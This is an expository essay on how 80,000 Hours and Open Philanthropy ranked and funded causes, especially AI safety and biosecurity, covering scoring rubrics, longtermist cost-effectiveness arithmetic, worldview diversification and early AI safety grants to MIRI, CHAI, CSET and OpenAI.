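On these figures, one extra person lowers the chance of catastrophe by three in a million. The framework's conversion table gives almost the same answer. The estimate depends on two guesses, the size of the risk and the 1 percent figure. Wiblin also referred to a "serious catastrophe", whereas the top of the scale refers to extinction. If only one in ten such catastrophes ended humanity's prospects, AI's score would fall by two points.

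### What future generations add to the score

In 2017 80,000 Hours also published an explanation of why the long-run future matters. Its *How to make a difference* later summarised the reasoning: future people may be very numerous, but they can't vote or buy anything. Their interests may therefore be neglected as well as large in scale. Suppose that society funds each problem in proportion to how much it cares, and that returns diminish in the usual way. If a donor cares ten times as much as other people about future generations, her money should then do ten times as much good helping them, by her own standards, as it does elsewhere.

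By a rough calculation, AI would score 12 for scale instead of 15 if the ranking left out later generations. A 3 percent chance over a century that AI would kill everyone alive, 7.5 billion people with perhaps 40 years left each, amounts to an expected loss of a little under 100 million years of life a year.

Pandemics also score about 12. The 1918 influenza killed 3 percent of the world's population, and 80,000 Hours estimated that an equally deadly pandemic today would kill 200 million people. One such pandemic a century would mean losing about 80 million years of life a year, which gives the score of about 12. Counting future generations raises the score only if the risk of extinction is above 1 in 1,000, because the framework uses the highest-scoring column. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so the score could stay at 12 or rise to almost 15. In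 *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, the 2020 profile that replaced its first one on biosecurity, 80,000 Hours guessed that spending was about $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality.

80,000 Hours estimated that people in poor countries lose between 200 million and 500 million years of healthy life a year to easily preventable disease, which it scored at about 13 points. The problem already received $300 billion a year.

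| Problem | Scale, present people only | Scale, future people included | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 24, rising to 27 |
| Pandemics | 12 | 12 to 15 | 4 | 4 (assumed) | 20, rising to 23 at most |
| Health in poor countries | 13 | 13 | 0 | 8 at most | 21 at most |

Wiblin scored AI 15, 8 and 4. The other scores come from applying the rubric to the figures above, with a very generous solvability score for health.

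80,000 Hours was reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems were at least four points apart, and treated a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. By that standard, counting future generations turned AI's lead over health in poor countries from a close call into a clear one, and may have moved pandemics from just behind health to just ahead. AI led even without counting them because it was so neglected, with health in poor countries receiving about 30,000 times as much money.

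According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, in 2016 80,000 Hours rated AI over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, its lowest-rated area, and offered a quiz in which readers could vary the assumptions behind the ratings. AI has stayed at the top of its list of the most pressing problems, and 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added more problems that advanced AI might cause.

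The ranking of factory farming shows the effect of longtermism more clearly. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi asked why factory farming ranked below AI. 80,000 Hours replied that the two scored about the same for neglectedness and solvability, but that AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects.

Even so, the rubric gives the future much less weight than strong longtermism would, so readers who followed the ranking were acting on a fairly mild form of the idea. The rubric treats one percentage point of extinction risk as equal to a billion years of healthy life each year. Over a century that comes to 100 billion years, so extinction would mean losing ten trillion, or about 33 times the remaining life of everyone alive. The loss would be hundreds of times larger still in the smallest future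 that Greaves and MacAskill consider, which has 10¹⁴ lives.

80,000 Hours called the exchange rates between columns extremely uncertain and did not believe that any problem was 10,000 times as pressing as another, even when the scores implied it. It also warned that a narrowly defined problem tends to score higher than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health. The method also works poorly for problems where partial progress is worth little. For example, if an AI system is safe only once researchers have solved every part of the problem, solving the first 1 percent does not remove 1 percent of the risk.

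### What to study and where to work

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced the first AI profile that April, a month before Karnofsky explained why AI had become a priority for Open Philanthropy. In the 2017 version, Wiblin wrote that technical research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. He thought it might suit anyone who could finish a PhD in computer science or another quantitative subject at a top 20 programme, even if they didn't yet have that background. The main employers were universities and companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. His example was Paul Christiano, a mathematics student who began writing about AI safety independently and then got a job at OpenAI.

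For people with other skills, Wiblin suggested research on strategy and policy, such as how to avoid an arms race or how governments should respond to mass unemployment. He thought this work needed more people but warned that they could easily do harm. Someone who told governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals might start the arms race she feared, and poor research could discredit the field. He also suggested operational and support jobs, and work to publicise the problem. To support its guide to AI policy careers, 80,000 Hours published a long interview with Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

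80,000 Hours' advice on biosecurity directed people towards older professions. It offered free coaching to people considering a biology PhD, medicine or security studies, and said it had already helped dozens plan careers in pandemic preparedness and introduced them to mentors. *We are not worried enough about the next pandemic* (2017), its interview with Howie Lempel, who had studied the subject for Open Philanthropy, came with suggestions of places to study and work and a link to Open Philanthropy's vacancies.

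80,000 Hours hardly needed longtermism to publicize biosecurity. It told listeners that a pandemic was probably the most likely disaster to kill more than ten million people in the next 20 years, which is a reason to act for anyone who cares about people alive today. COVID-19 began just over two years later.

80,000 Hours called the careers it most wanted suitable people to enter "priority paths". 80,000 Hours (2019) explained in its review of 2018 that its articles told people about these paths, and its staff then helped the best-suited readers with advice, introductions and placement in specific jobs. The largest career changes it recorded in 2017 were mostly moves into technical AI safety, other AI roles, effective altruist charities, earning to give (which no longer ranked first) and biosecurity.

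### Counting plan changes

80,000 Hours could not observe whether a career had made a catastrophe less likely, so it counted plan changes. Its *Annual review December 2017* defines a significant plan change as a report from someone who has switched paths because of the organisation and expects to do more good as a result.

Some of these changes mattered far more than others, so staff rated each one 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and added up the points. A typical 1 was a reader's pledge to give at least 10 percent of her income to charity, with expected donations about average for people who made that pledge. Staff valued a 10 as much as ten such pledges, and they generally gave at least a 10 to a successful move into a priority path. In 2017 the number of 10s rose from 19 to 50, and staff also recorded ten 100s and one 1,000. The year's total was roughly 2,400 points, double that of 2016.

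At face value, those last eleven people account for 2,000 of the points. This may be accurate, since a few researchers can do more good than hundreds of modest donors, but it makes the total very sensitive to a handful of judgments. If staff had rated the top person 100 instead of 1,000, the year's total would have been more than a third lower.

The total also depended on what people said about their own motives. Someone who credited an adviser with a new career might have found it a year later anyway, and someone who intended to enter AI safety might not end up working in it. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours admits that it had been "overly credulous" about how easy it is to cause career changes and had not investigated such claims sceptically enough. It also lists as a mistake its unrealistic target of tripling the points in a year, which it abandoned. Staff later said that more thought about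 their plans and metrics could have spared them several months of less effective work. The points did not grow in 2018.

Under this measure, moves into AI safety earned 10 points or more because 80,000 Hours already believed that AI safety was among the best things to work on. Rising totals could therefore show that more people were following the advice, but not that the advice was right. More checking would not have fixed this deeper problem.

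### Many applicants, few jobs

By 2019, some people who had followed the advice were complaining that it sent large numbers of them after very few jobs. According to the AI profile, spending on AI safety grew from $3 million in 2015 to $9 million in 2017. At the framework's rate of about $100,000 a person, that increase would pay for about 60 new posts worldwide over two years, which even a small fraction of 80,000 Hours' readers could fill many times over.

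The scores estimate the value of one more person working on a problem and were never meant to guide a large group. That value falls as more people join. If a hundred newcomers joined a field of a hundred, the next one would make about half as much difference as the first. 80,000 Hours advised large groups to spread over several problems, with each member looking for the work in which they had the greatest advantage over the others, but this advice is much harder to remember than a single ranked list with AI at the top.

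A field can be short of talent and still reject many applicants. How much a successful applicant adds depends on how much better she is than the runner-up, as in MacAskill's argument about replaceability. If the best candidates are nearly equal, any one of them could withdraw and make little difference. If one is far better than the rest, she is very hard to replace, and the others were never close to getting the job. Neither case is encouraging for a typical applicant, who may have spent years preparing for the job.

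80,000 Hours replied that the shortages had always been of particular skills. It acknowledged in *Our mistakes* that it had not said clearly enough that people could do as much good outside effective altruist organisations. That option was more useful to a biologist, who could look for work in a health ministry or a university, than to someone who had retrained for AI safety, a field that by Wiblin's estimate employed fewer than 100 people in 2017.

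## 2016–2021: How much to give to the long-term future

Open Philanthropy expected to give away billions of dollars, so it had to decide how much each problem should get, whereas someone choosing a career can just pick the top problem. Karnofsky was still unsure how much weight future generations deserved, but between 2016 and 2021 he and his staff worked out a way to spend heavily to help them.

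### Betting on rare successes

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) compared two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considered them equally promising. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy looks like the second grant, with a few enormous successes, or "hits", making up for many failures.

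Karnofsky's evidence was mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that helped start the Green Revolution in farming, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He also argued that foundations are unusually well placed to take such risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience.

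He drew some conclusions that would have looked odd at GiveWell. He thought staff should not insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to defend every grant fully in writing. He also thought they should not go to extremes to avoid echo chambers, since the few people who see promise in a neglected idea will often be friends. As safeguards, he wanted staff to disclose those friendships, look for the best counterarguments and understand the most important issues themselves.

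A good portfolio of long shots can look like a bad one. If each of ten grants has a 10 percent chance of success, all ten will fail about 35 percent of the time. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to get it done.

This approach does not inherently favour the long-term future, since a campaign for prison reform can also be a hit. Open Philanthropy still needed a way to compare a hit that helps people alive today with one that helps chickens or people not yet born.

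### The case for backing several worldviews

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morals or how to handle uncertainty, which are often hard to separate.

His clearest example was chickens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, or one per cent spent. A donor who values a hen's year as highly as a person's should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as the charity, and one who values it a hundredth as much should still think them 100 times as good. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns achieve nothing.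 Very few views make the two options roughly equal, so a funder that follows only its best guess will put all its money into one of them.

Karnofsky's first argument against doing that was diminishing returns. He guessed that, in a field such as AI safety or farm animal welfare, ten times the money might do only twice the good. Imagine ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good a bet as each of the others, and a budget of ten equal portions. The good that one portion does under an ordinary worldview is one unit:

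*one portion for each worldview: 5 + 9 = 14 units*

*all ten portions for the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10 units*

Spreading the money gives the better result here. But if we change the 5 to 100, spreading gives 109 units and concentrating gives 200. The two options are equal when one worldview is nine times as good as the rest, and longtermists usually claim a far bigger advantage. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for spreading fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. But after allowing for doubts about expected-value calculations themselves, he thought the plausible worldviews were in "the same ballpark".

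His second argument treats worldviews as people with different values. If they had to agree on rules before knowing who would end up rich, they might agree that whoever did would put some money into the others' favourite causes. In the example above, the rich one loses half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and each of the others gets something instead of nothing. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings.

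Fairness is a stronger argument for near-term giving than diminishing returns because it doesn't depend on how large the long-term future is. But Open Philanthropy applied it only to worldviews it already found plausible, and a funder that chose different worldviews could use the same argument to justify a very different portfolio.

The third argument was option value. Karnofsky had recently changed his mind on several big questions and expected to do so again. If Open Philanthropy had experienced staff in many causes, it could quickly expand whichever one later looked best. It could also advise donors who didn't share its best guess. These benefits go mostly to large funders, and he did not recommend diversification to someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

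### Buckets and their funding bars

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into buckets, with staff spending each bucket according to one worldview. There would be three main buckets, plus some money for practical purposes that might overlap with them.

| Purpose | What a grant should do | Proposal in January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-termist | Improve the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation | Probably at least 50% of all available capital |
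| Near-termist, human-centric | Improve human lives over a shorter period | No figure |
| Near-termist, animal-inclusive | Improve lives over a shorter period, giving animals significant weight | A substantial amount, with no figure |
| Straightforward charity | Help people in need without relying on speculative claims | About 10% of capital |
| Policy work | Build expertise and influence policy | At least $50 million a year for about five years |
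| Scientific research | Build expertise and support promising science | At least $50 million a year for about five years |

The buckets were a way around a problem with common units: the choice of unit can change who gets the money even when the funder's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a funder gives equal odds to two views, that a hen matters 1 percent as much as a person and that it doesn't matter at all. If the funder counts in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5 percent of a person on average, and hens get most of the money because helping them is so cheap. If the funder counts in hens, a person is worth 100 hens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and people get the money.

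Longtermism raises a similar difficulty. Karnofsky's intuition was that improving existing lives mattered far more than making more happy lives possible. But he thought the chance was "easily over 10%" that he would eventually value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as much as a count of present lives implied. Ten percent of a trillion is 100 billion, so a single calculation would leave no money for other causes. He thought it unfair to settle the matter that way, because distrust of speculative calculations was one of the main reasons for rejecting longtermism.

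Each bucket needs its own funding bar. Staff ask how much good the last dollar in a bucket would do, and they make a grant if it would do more good per dollar than that. Otherwise they save the money. A long-termist grant therefore has to do more good than later long-termist grants, but not necessarily more than bednets. Before this, Open Philanthropy had roughly compared grants in every cause with giving cash to poor people.

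The size of each share was harder to justify. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described two simple methods in the January 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. A funder can divide money according to how likely it thinks each worldview is to be right, or give everything to the worldview with the most at stake, which would probably be longtermism. Open Philanthropy wanted something in between. It also considered imaginary bargains in which the longtermist bucket would get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out to be surprisingly high, and less if it was low.

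Karnofsky thought long-termism did well on most of these tests. The stakes were enormous, few other philanthropists were interested, and advanced AI might make this an unusually good time to act. The figure of 50 percent was a judgment about how far to compromise, not the result of a formula, and Moskovitz and Tuna had the final say.

To set a budget for straightforward charity, Open Philanthropy staff split the 10 percent share in half. One half was 5 percent of each year's giving, so that some money would always go to clear, well-supported ways of helping the poor. The other half was 5 percent of all the capital, which GiveWell could spend quickly or slowly. GiveWell chose a pace close to the fastest on offer, which would have used up that half in five years. After subtracting money already promised to GiveWell's own work and checking that the change from the previous year wasn't too abrupt,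 Open Philanthropy settled on $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

The proposed 50 percent was also a share of capital, most of which would go unspent for years. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had decided for the time being to hold more in reserve instead of expanding its budgets. Long-termist projects were generally less ready for funding than near-termist ones, so spending freely in 2018 might have left less for better long-termist projects that appeared later. Beckstead began leading investigations into the beliefs that most influenced the budget, such as how likely transformative AI was by 2036.

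### Two chief executives

In 2021 Open Philanthropy divided its management along the same line. Berger became co-chief executive with Karnofsky, and both reported to the board. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and efforts to recruit more people to work on protecting the long-run future. Berger took charge of global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes.

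When judging a grant, Karnofsky's staff tended to ask how much it would raise the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future, while Berger's staff tended to ask how much it would increase wellbeing or health, measured for example in years of life. Berger's staff also gave more weight to evidence and track record, and he could expect to recognise results within about ten years. It might take decades to learn whether some of the main premises of the longtermist work were right.

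Open Philanthropy also stopped calling Berger's side "near-termist" and renamed it "Global Health and Wellbeing", because the old name suggested that his team didn't care about future generations. Many of the team's grants, including those for policy advocacy and science, still had a low chance of success.

Neither executive now had to convince the other before making a grant. This was a sensible way to protect both programmes from one person's change of mind, but it did not settle how much money each programme should have.

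### What it costs to reduce a risk

The longtermist test calls for estimates like the one that Millett and Snyder-Beattie published for biosecurity in 2017. It has this form:

*cost per year of life saved = cost of the programme ÷ (chance of extinction × share of that chance removed × years of life lost if it happens)*

In Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example, a $250 billion health programme removes 1 percent of a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction. If ten billion people lived for another million years, they would have 10¹⁶ years of life between them. The programme would then save about 4.5 billion years of life in expectation, at $55 each, which is less than the $100 that Karnofsky quoted for GiveWell's top charity.

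If only the chance of extinction changes, the programme's cost per year of life ranges from 12.5 cents at 1 in 50, the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range, to $1,500 at 1 in 600,000, the bottom. The programme is more cost-effective than the $100 charity only if the risk is above 1 in 40,000, and their three methods gave estimates on both sides of that figure.

Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours includes another estimate, for the "last dollar" of longtermist spending. Open Philanthropy was fairly confident that its near-termist side could spend all of the capital reasonably well. It wanted to know whether the longtermist side could too, without relying on tiny chances of vast benefits. Staff looked at research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which could absorb a lot of money. They estimated that billions of dollars would buy a small fraction of a "world saved". Dividing the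 cost by that fraction gave about $200 trillion per world saved.

At that price, $1 billion lowers existential risk by 0.0005 percentage points, and a reduction of 0.01 points costs $20 billion. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the smallest of the three figures that Greaves and MacAskill used, this works out to $2 per life saved, compared with about $4,000 at GiveWell's best charities.

If the research removed only a hundredth as much risk as Open Philanthropy thought, saving a life would cost $200, still 20 times cheaper than GiveWell's figure. The comparison therefore holds even if the estimate of the research's effect is far too high, but it is much more sensitive to the number of future lives. Under Open Philanthropy's original risk estimate, the cost per life matches GiveWell's at 50 billion lives, or five centuries with ten billion lives in each. If only the eight billion people alive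 today are counted, the cost rises to $25,000 a life. However, Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism.

Cotra described the estimate as conservative and said that Open Philanthropy considered AI safety more cost-effective. The $200 trillion figure is best read as a lower bound on the value of longtermist spending. A grantmaker who used it as the funding bar would approve almost anything, including projects far worse than others already available.

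### Toby Ord's estimates

*The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gave longtermists probabilities to use in such calculations. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He put the chance of one from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10, and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were about 1 in 1,000 each, and for asteroids about 1 in 1,000,000.

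These numbers are Ord's judgments, and the evidence behind the one for asteroids is far better than the evidence behind the one for AI. He thought any of the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. *The price is right* defends using such numbers on the grounds that even doing nothing relies on a guess that the risk is low, so people might as well use their best guess.

Even rough estimates of risk can rule out some spending. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how to combine them with a price for reducing risk. If a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is worth $20 billion, eliminating all the asteroid risk that Ord estimates is worth $200 million. The limit is $200 billion for climate change and $20 trillion for AI. An error of a factor of three in the risk estimates would hardly affect the order of the three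 limits.

### When high risk makes safety worth less

David Thorstad, a philosopher and an editor of *Essays on Longtermism*, argues that a larger risk of catastrophe makes prevention less valuable in one respect, because a world that escapes one catastrophe may soon suffer another. A larger risk also seems to make prevention more valuable, since there is more danger to remove.

Suppose that every century has a 1 in 6 chance of ending in extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last six centuries in total, including this one. A programme that removes 1 percent of this century's risk lowers it by 1 in 600, so the gain is:

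*1/600 × 6 centuries = 0.01 centuries, or one year*

The result is the same for any constant risk. If the risk is 1 in 100 per century, the programme lowers it by 1 in 10,000, but survivors can expect 100 centuries, so the gain is again one year. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only the value of one century.

This shrinks the million-year future in the biosecurity calculation to 600 years and raises the cost of saving a year of life from $55 to about $92,000. That version is a little unfair, since it combines a very high overall risk with a low risk from pandemics. Using Ord's 1 in 30 risk for engineered pandemics as well lowers the cost to $125, close to the bednet figure. In the last-dollar estimate, six centuries contain 60 billion lives, so saving one costs about $3,300, only slightly less than at GiveWell's best charities.

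*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* applies the point to Bostrom's scenario in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years. With lifespans of a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, and Bostrom valued a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this must be a reduction in the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about 1 in 540,000 in every century. A project that makes only this century safer would achieve far less than that.

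Thorstad also says that longtermists neglect population dynamics. The calculations above assume that the population stays at ten billion indefinitely. If it averaged one billion, saving a year of life through biosecurity would cost $550 instead of $55. He concludes that many authors have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk, often by many orders of magnitude.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Humanity has recently acquired the means to destroy itself and may later learn to control them, or spread so widely through space that no single disaster could kill everyone. Cotra had acknowledged in her interview that without a safer era to come, the effect of reducing risk today gets "washed out", and that a long future on Earth might not be enough to make existential risk the top priority.

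If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and then falls to 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one. The same 1 percent programme then gains almost 17 centuries instead of one year. The gain is this large only if the danger passes quickly. If the danger lasts for ten centuries, the gain falls to about three centuries, because humanity will probably die out before the safe period starts. If it lasts for 50 centuries, the gain is little more than a year.

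Even a small chance of a safe period can support the longtermist case. In the 2018 post, Karnofsky estimated a chance of over 10 percent that a civilisation that survived the next few hundred years could become extremely large and much better protected against catastrophe. A 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century would still make the programme worth more than 160 times as much as it is under constant risk. This answers Thorstad's arithmetic, but it makes a speculative future dominate the calculation again. Open Philanthropy had set up its buckets partly to keep such a calculation from deciding where all the money went.

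## 2015–2021: The first large grants for AI safety

In 2015, donors interested in AI safety had hardly any organizations to fund. Karnofsky reported that MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year, and a couple of newer groups had just started. Over the next six years, a handful of donors paid for university research, PhD students, a think tank and a seat on the board of an AI developer.

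### The Future of Life Institute's competition

In January 2015, soon after the conference that helped change Open Philanthropy's view of AI, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015). The institute planned to award about $6 million in a first round, and nearly 300 teams applied.

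Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, who also joined the review panel. They decided that $6 million would not be enough to fund all the good proposals, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. That July the institute announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Some teams would study how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, and others would study autonomous weapons or the effects of AI on the economy.

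This was the first set of grants aimed openly at mainstream academics who might work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy cared about the impression it made because good researchers who wasted weeks on a failed application might never try again. The extra money also let the institute fund one- and two-year projects and still use all of Musk's gift, which it had to spend in equal parts over three years.

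Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's contribution, which was roughly $150,000 for each project it made possible. Six of the eight were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Across the whole programme, staff identified four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow and nine more that Open Philanthropy might have funded on its own. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway.

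The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by its grantees. But the competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, so its staff thought they had probably contributed little to those totals. Lempel believed the grant had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

Staff also became more worried that researchers would describe work they already wanted to do as AI safety. A funder can reduce that risk by choosing people who already care about the problem, and Open Philanthropy's other academic grants tended to go to such people.

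### A Berkeley centre and 41 students

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, whose support for Bostrom's book had impressed Karnofsky, would lead it. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* argues that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier to enter. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five years for more research and student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

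From 2018, Open Philanthropy also supported individual PhD students in machine learning through its AI Fellows programme. Applicants needed academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. The grant amounts are estimates for up to five years of support.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
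| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | No figure | 11 | $1,840,000 |

The figures for the first three years come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*. The 2021 figures come from Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy reports four fellows and $1 million for that year. The last row also comes from Open Philanthropy.

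The fellowship cost about $9 million for 41 students, or $220,000 each. It rejected more than 95 percent of applicants in each of the first four years, so it probably picked people who would have had good careers in machine learning anyway. It could still have changed what they worked on, but counting their later successes would not show whether it did.

### Paying for research it doubted

Four years after Karnofsky turned MIRI down, Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI before making the grant, and the review it published was unusually thorough for such a small charity.

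MIRI chose five of its recent results for review. Most were about how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has no time to prove. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, divided the written papers among themselves, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day.

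The advisers were not impressed, and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that made AI urgent for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy therefore rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

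Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI the $500,000, for several reasons. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values long before most academics took an interest. Its pessimism about standard methods added variety to a tiny field. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. And the reviewers might have been wrong, since hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the work. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from the review, but a funder can't accept that defence from every applicant.

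A year later Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* gives the main reason as one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after hearing its advisers' opinions, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The grant is a pure example of hits-based giving. But a funder that keeps looking for an enthusiast will usually find one, so a single glowing review is weaker evidence after a long search than at the start.

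Open Philanthropy kept increasing its support for MIRI. In February 2019 it granted $2,652,500 over two years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant yet, $7,703,750 over two years. By then a committee set the amounts by combining its members' judgments, but Open Philanthropy's view of the basic pros and cons of funding MIRI had changed little. In all, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million, though it never became convinced of MIRI's research.

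That December, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that the line of research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities and called for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than people. Judged by technical results, the grants were mostly unsuccessful. Open Philanthropy had also funded MIRI because it tended to raise problems early, and the value of that is harder to judge.

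### A think tank in Washington

Dewey had complained that no academic discipline trained people for AI strategy. The largest AI grant Karnofsky reported for 2018 was meant to help fill that gap. It funded the first five years of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which opened in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

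The reasoning was that AI would be more likely to benefit society if policymakers had good advice about it. People who aren't longtermists can agree with that, and the centre mostly studied nearer-term questions, such as which countries could make advanced computer chips. Several of its staff moved into the Biden administration, which restricted exports of such chips to China in 2022. Their moves are good evidence that the centre produced people the government wanted. It is much less clear whether the centre's work made an AI catastrophe less likely, because export controls may slow a rival down or intensify a race with it.

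### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit a little over a year old. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and in return Karnofsky would join its board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership.

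Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI's research to be useful in its own right, but it made the grant mainly to gain access and influence. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on aligning AI with human values and for serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to meet leading researchers and make safety a more respectable career in the industry.

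Open Philanthropy expected readers to ask why OpenAI was getting so much more than any safety group had. It argued that AI safety mattered most if transformative AI came within 20 years. In that case, it thought, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected a relationship with OpenAI to be useful in many possible futures, whereas a particular line of research might suit only one. OpenAI had other donors, so the grant would not make it dependent on Open Philanthropy.

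OpenAI initially stressed that AI should be spread widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret, though by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI.

According to a disclosure at the bottom of the page, Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

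The friendships are the most obvious conflict of interest, but the advisers' influence on Open Philanthropy's reasoning may have mattered more. Open Philanthropy said it relied largely on its technical advisers when it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its criteria. Two of those advisers were on OpenAI's payroll. Amodei had also helped to form Karnofsky's view that transformative AI might come within 20 years, and much of the case for the grant's size depended on that view. Open Philanthropy did consult other AI laboratories and safety organisations. Its disclosure of the conflicts let outsiders see the problem but did not make up for the lack of independent judgment.

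### What the seat achieved

Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, whether the two organisations' aims still matched, and whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did.

OpenAI remained a leader, and its language models made it one of the most important AI developers in the world. Open Philanthropy had thought this fairly likely if AI advanced quickly, and on this point the advisers with the conflict of interest gave good advice.

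Outsiders have almost no way to judge what the partnership changed. People close to the grant have said that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, and that his presence led to improvements they could not discuss because of confidentiality. That may be true, but a public assessment should give little weight to undisclosed improvements.

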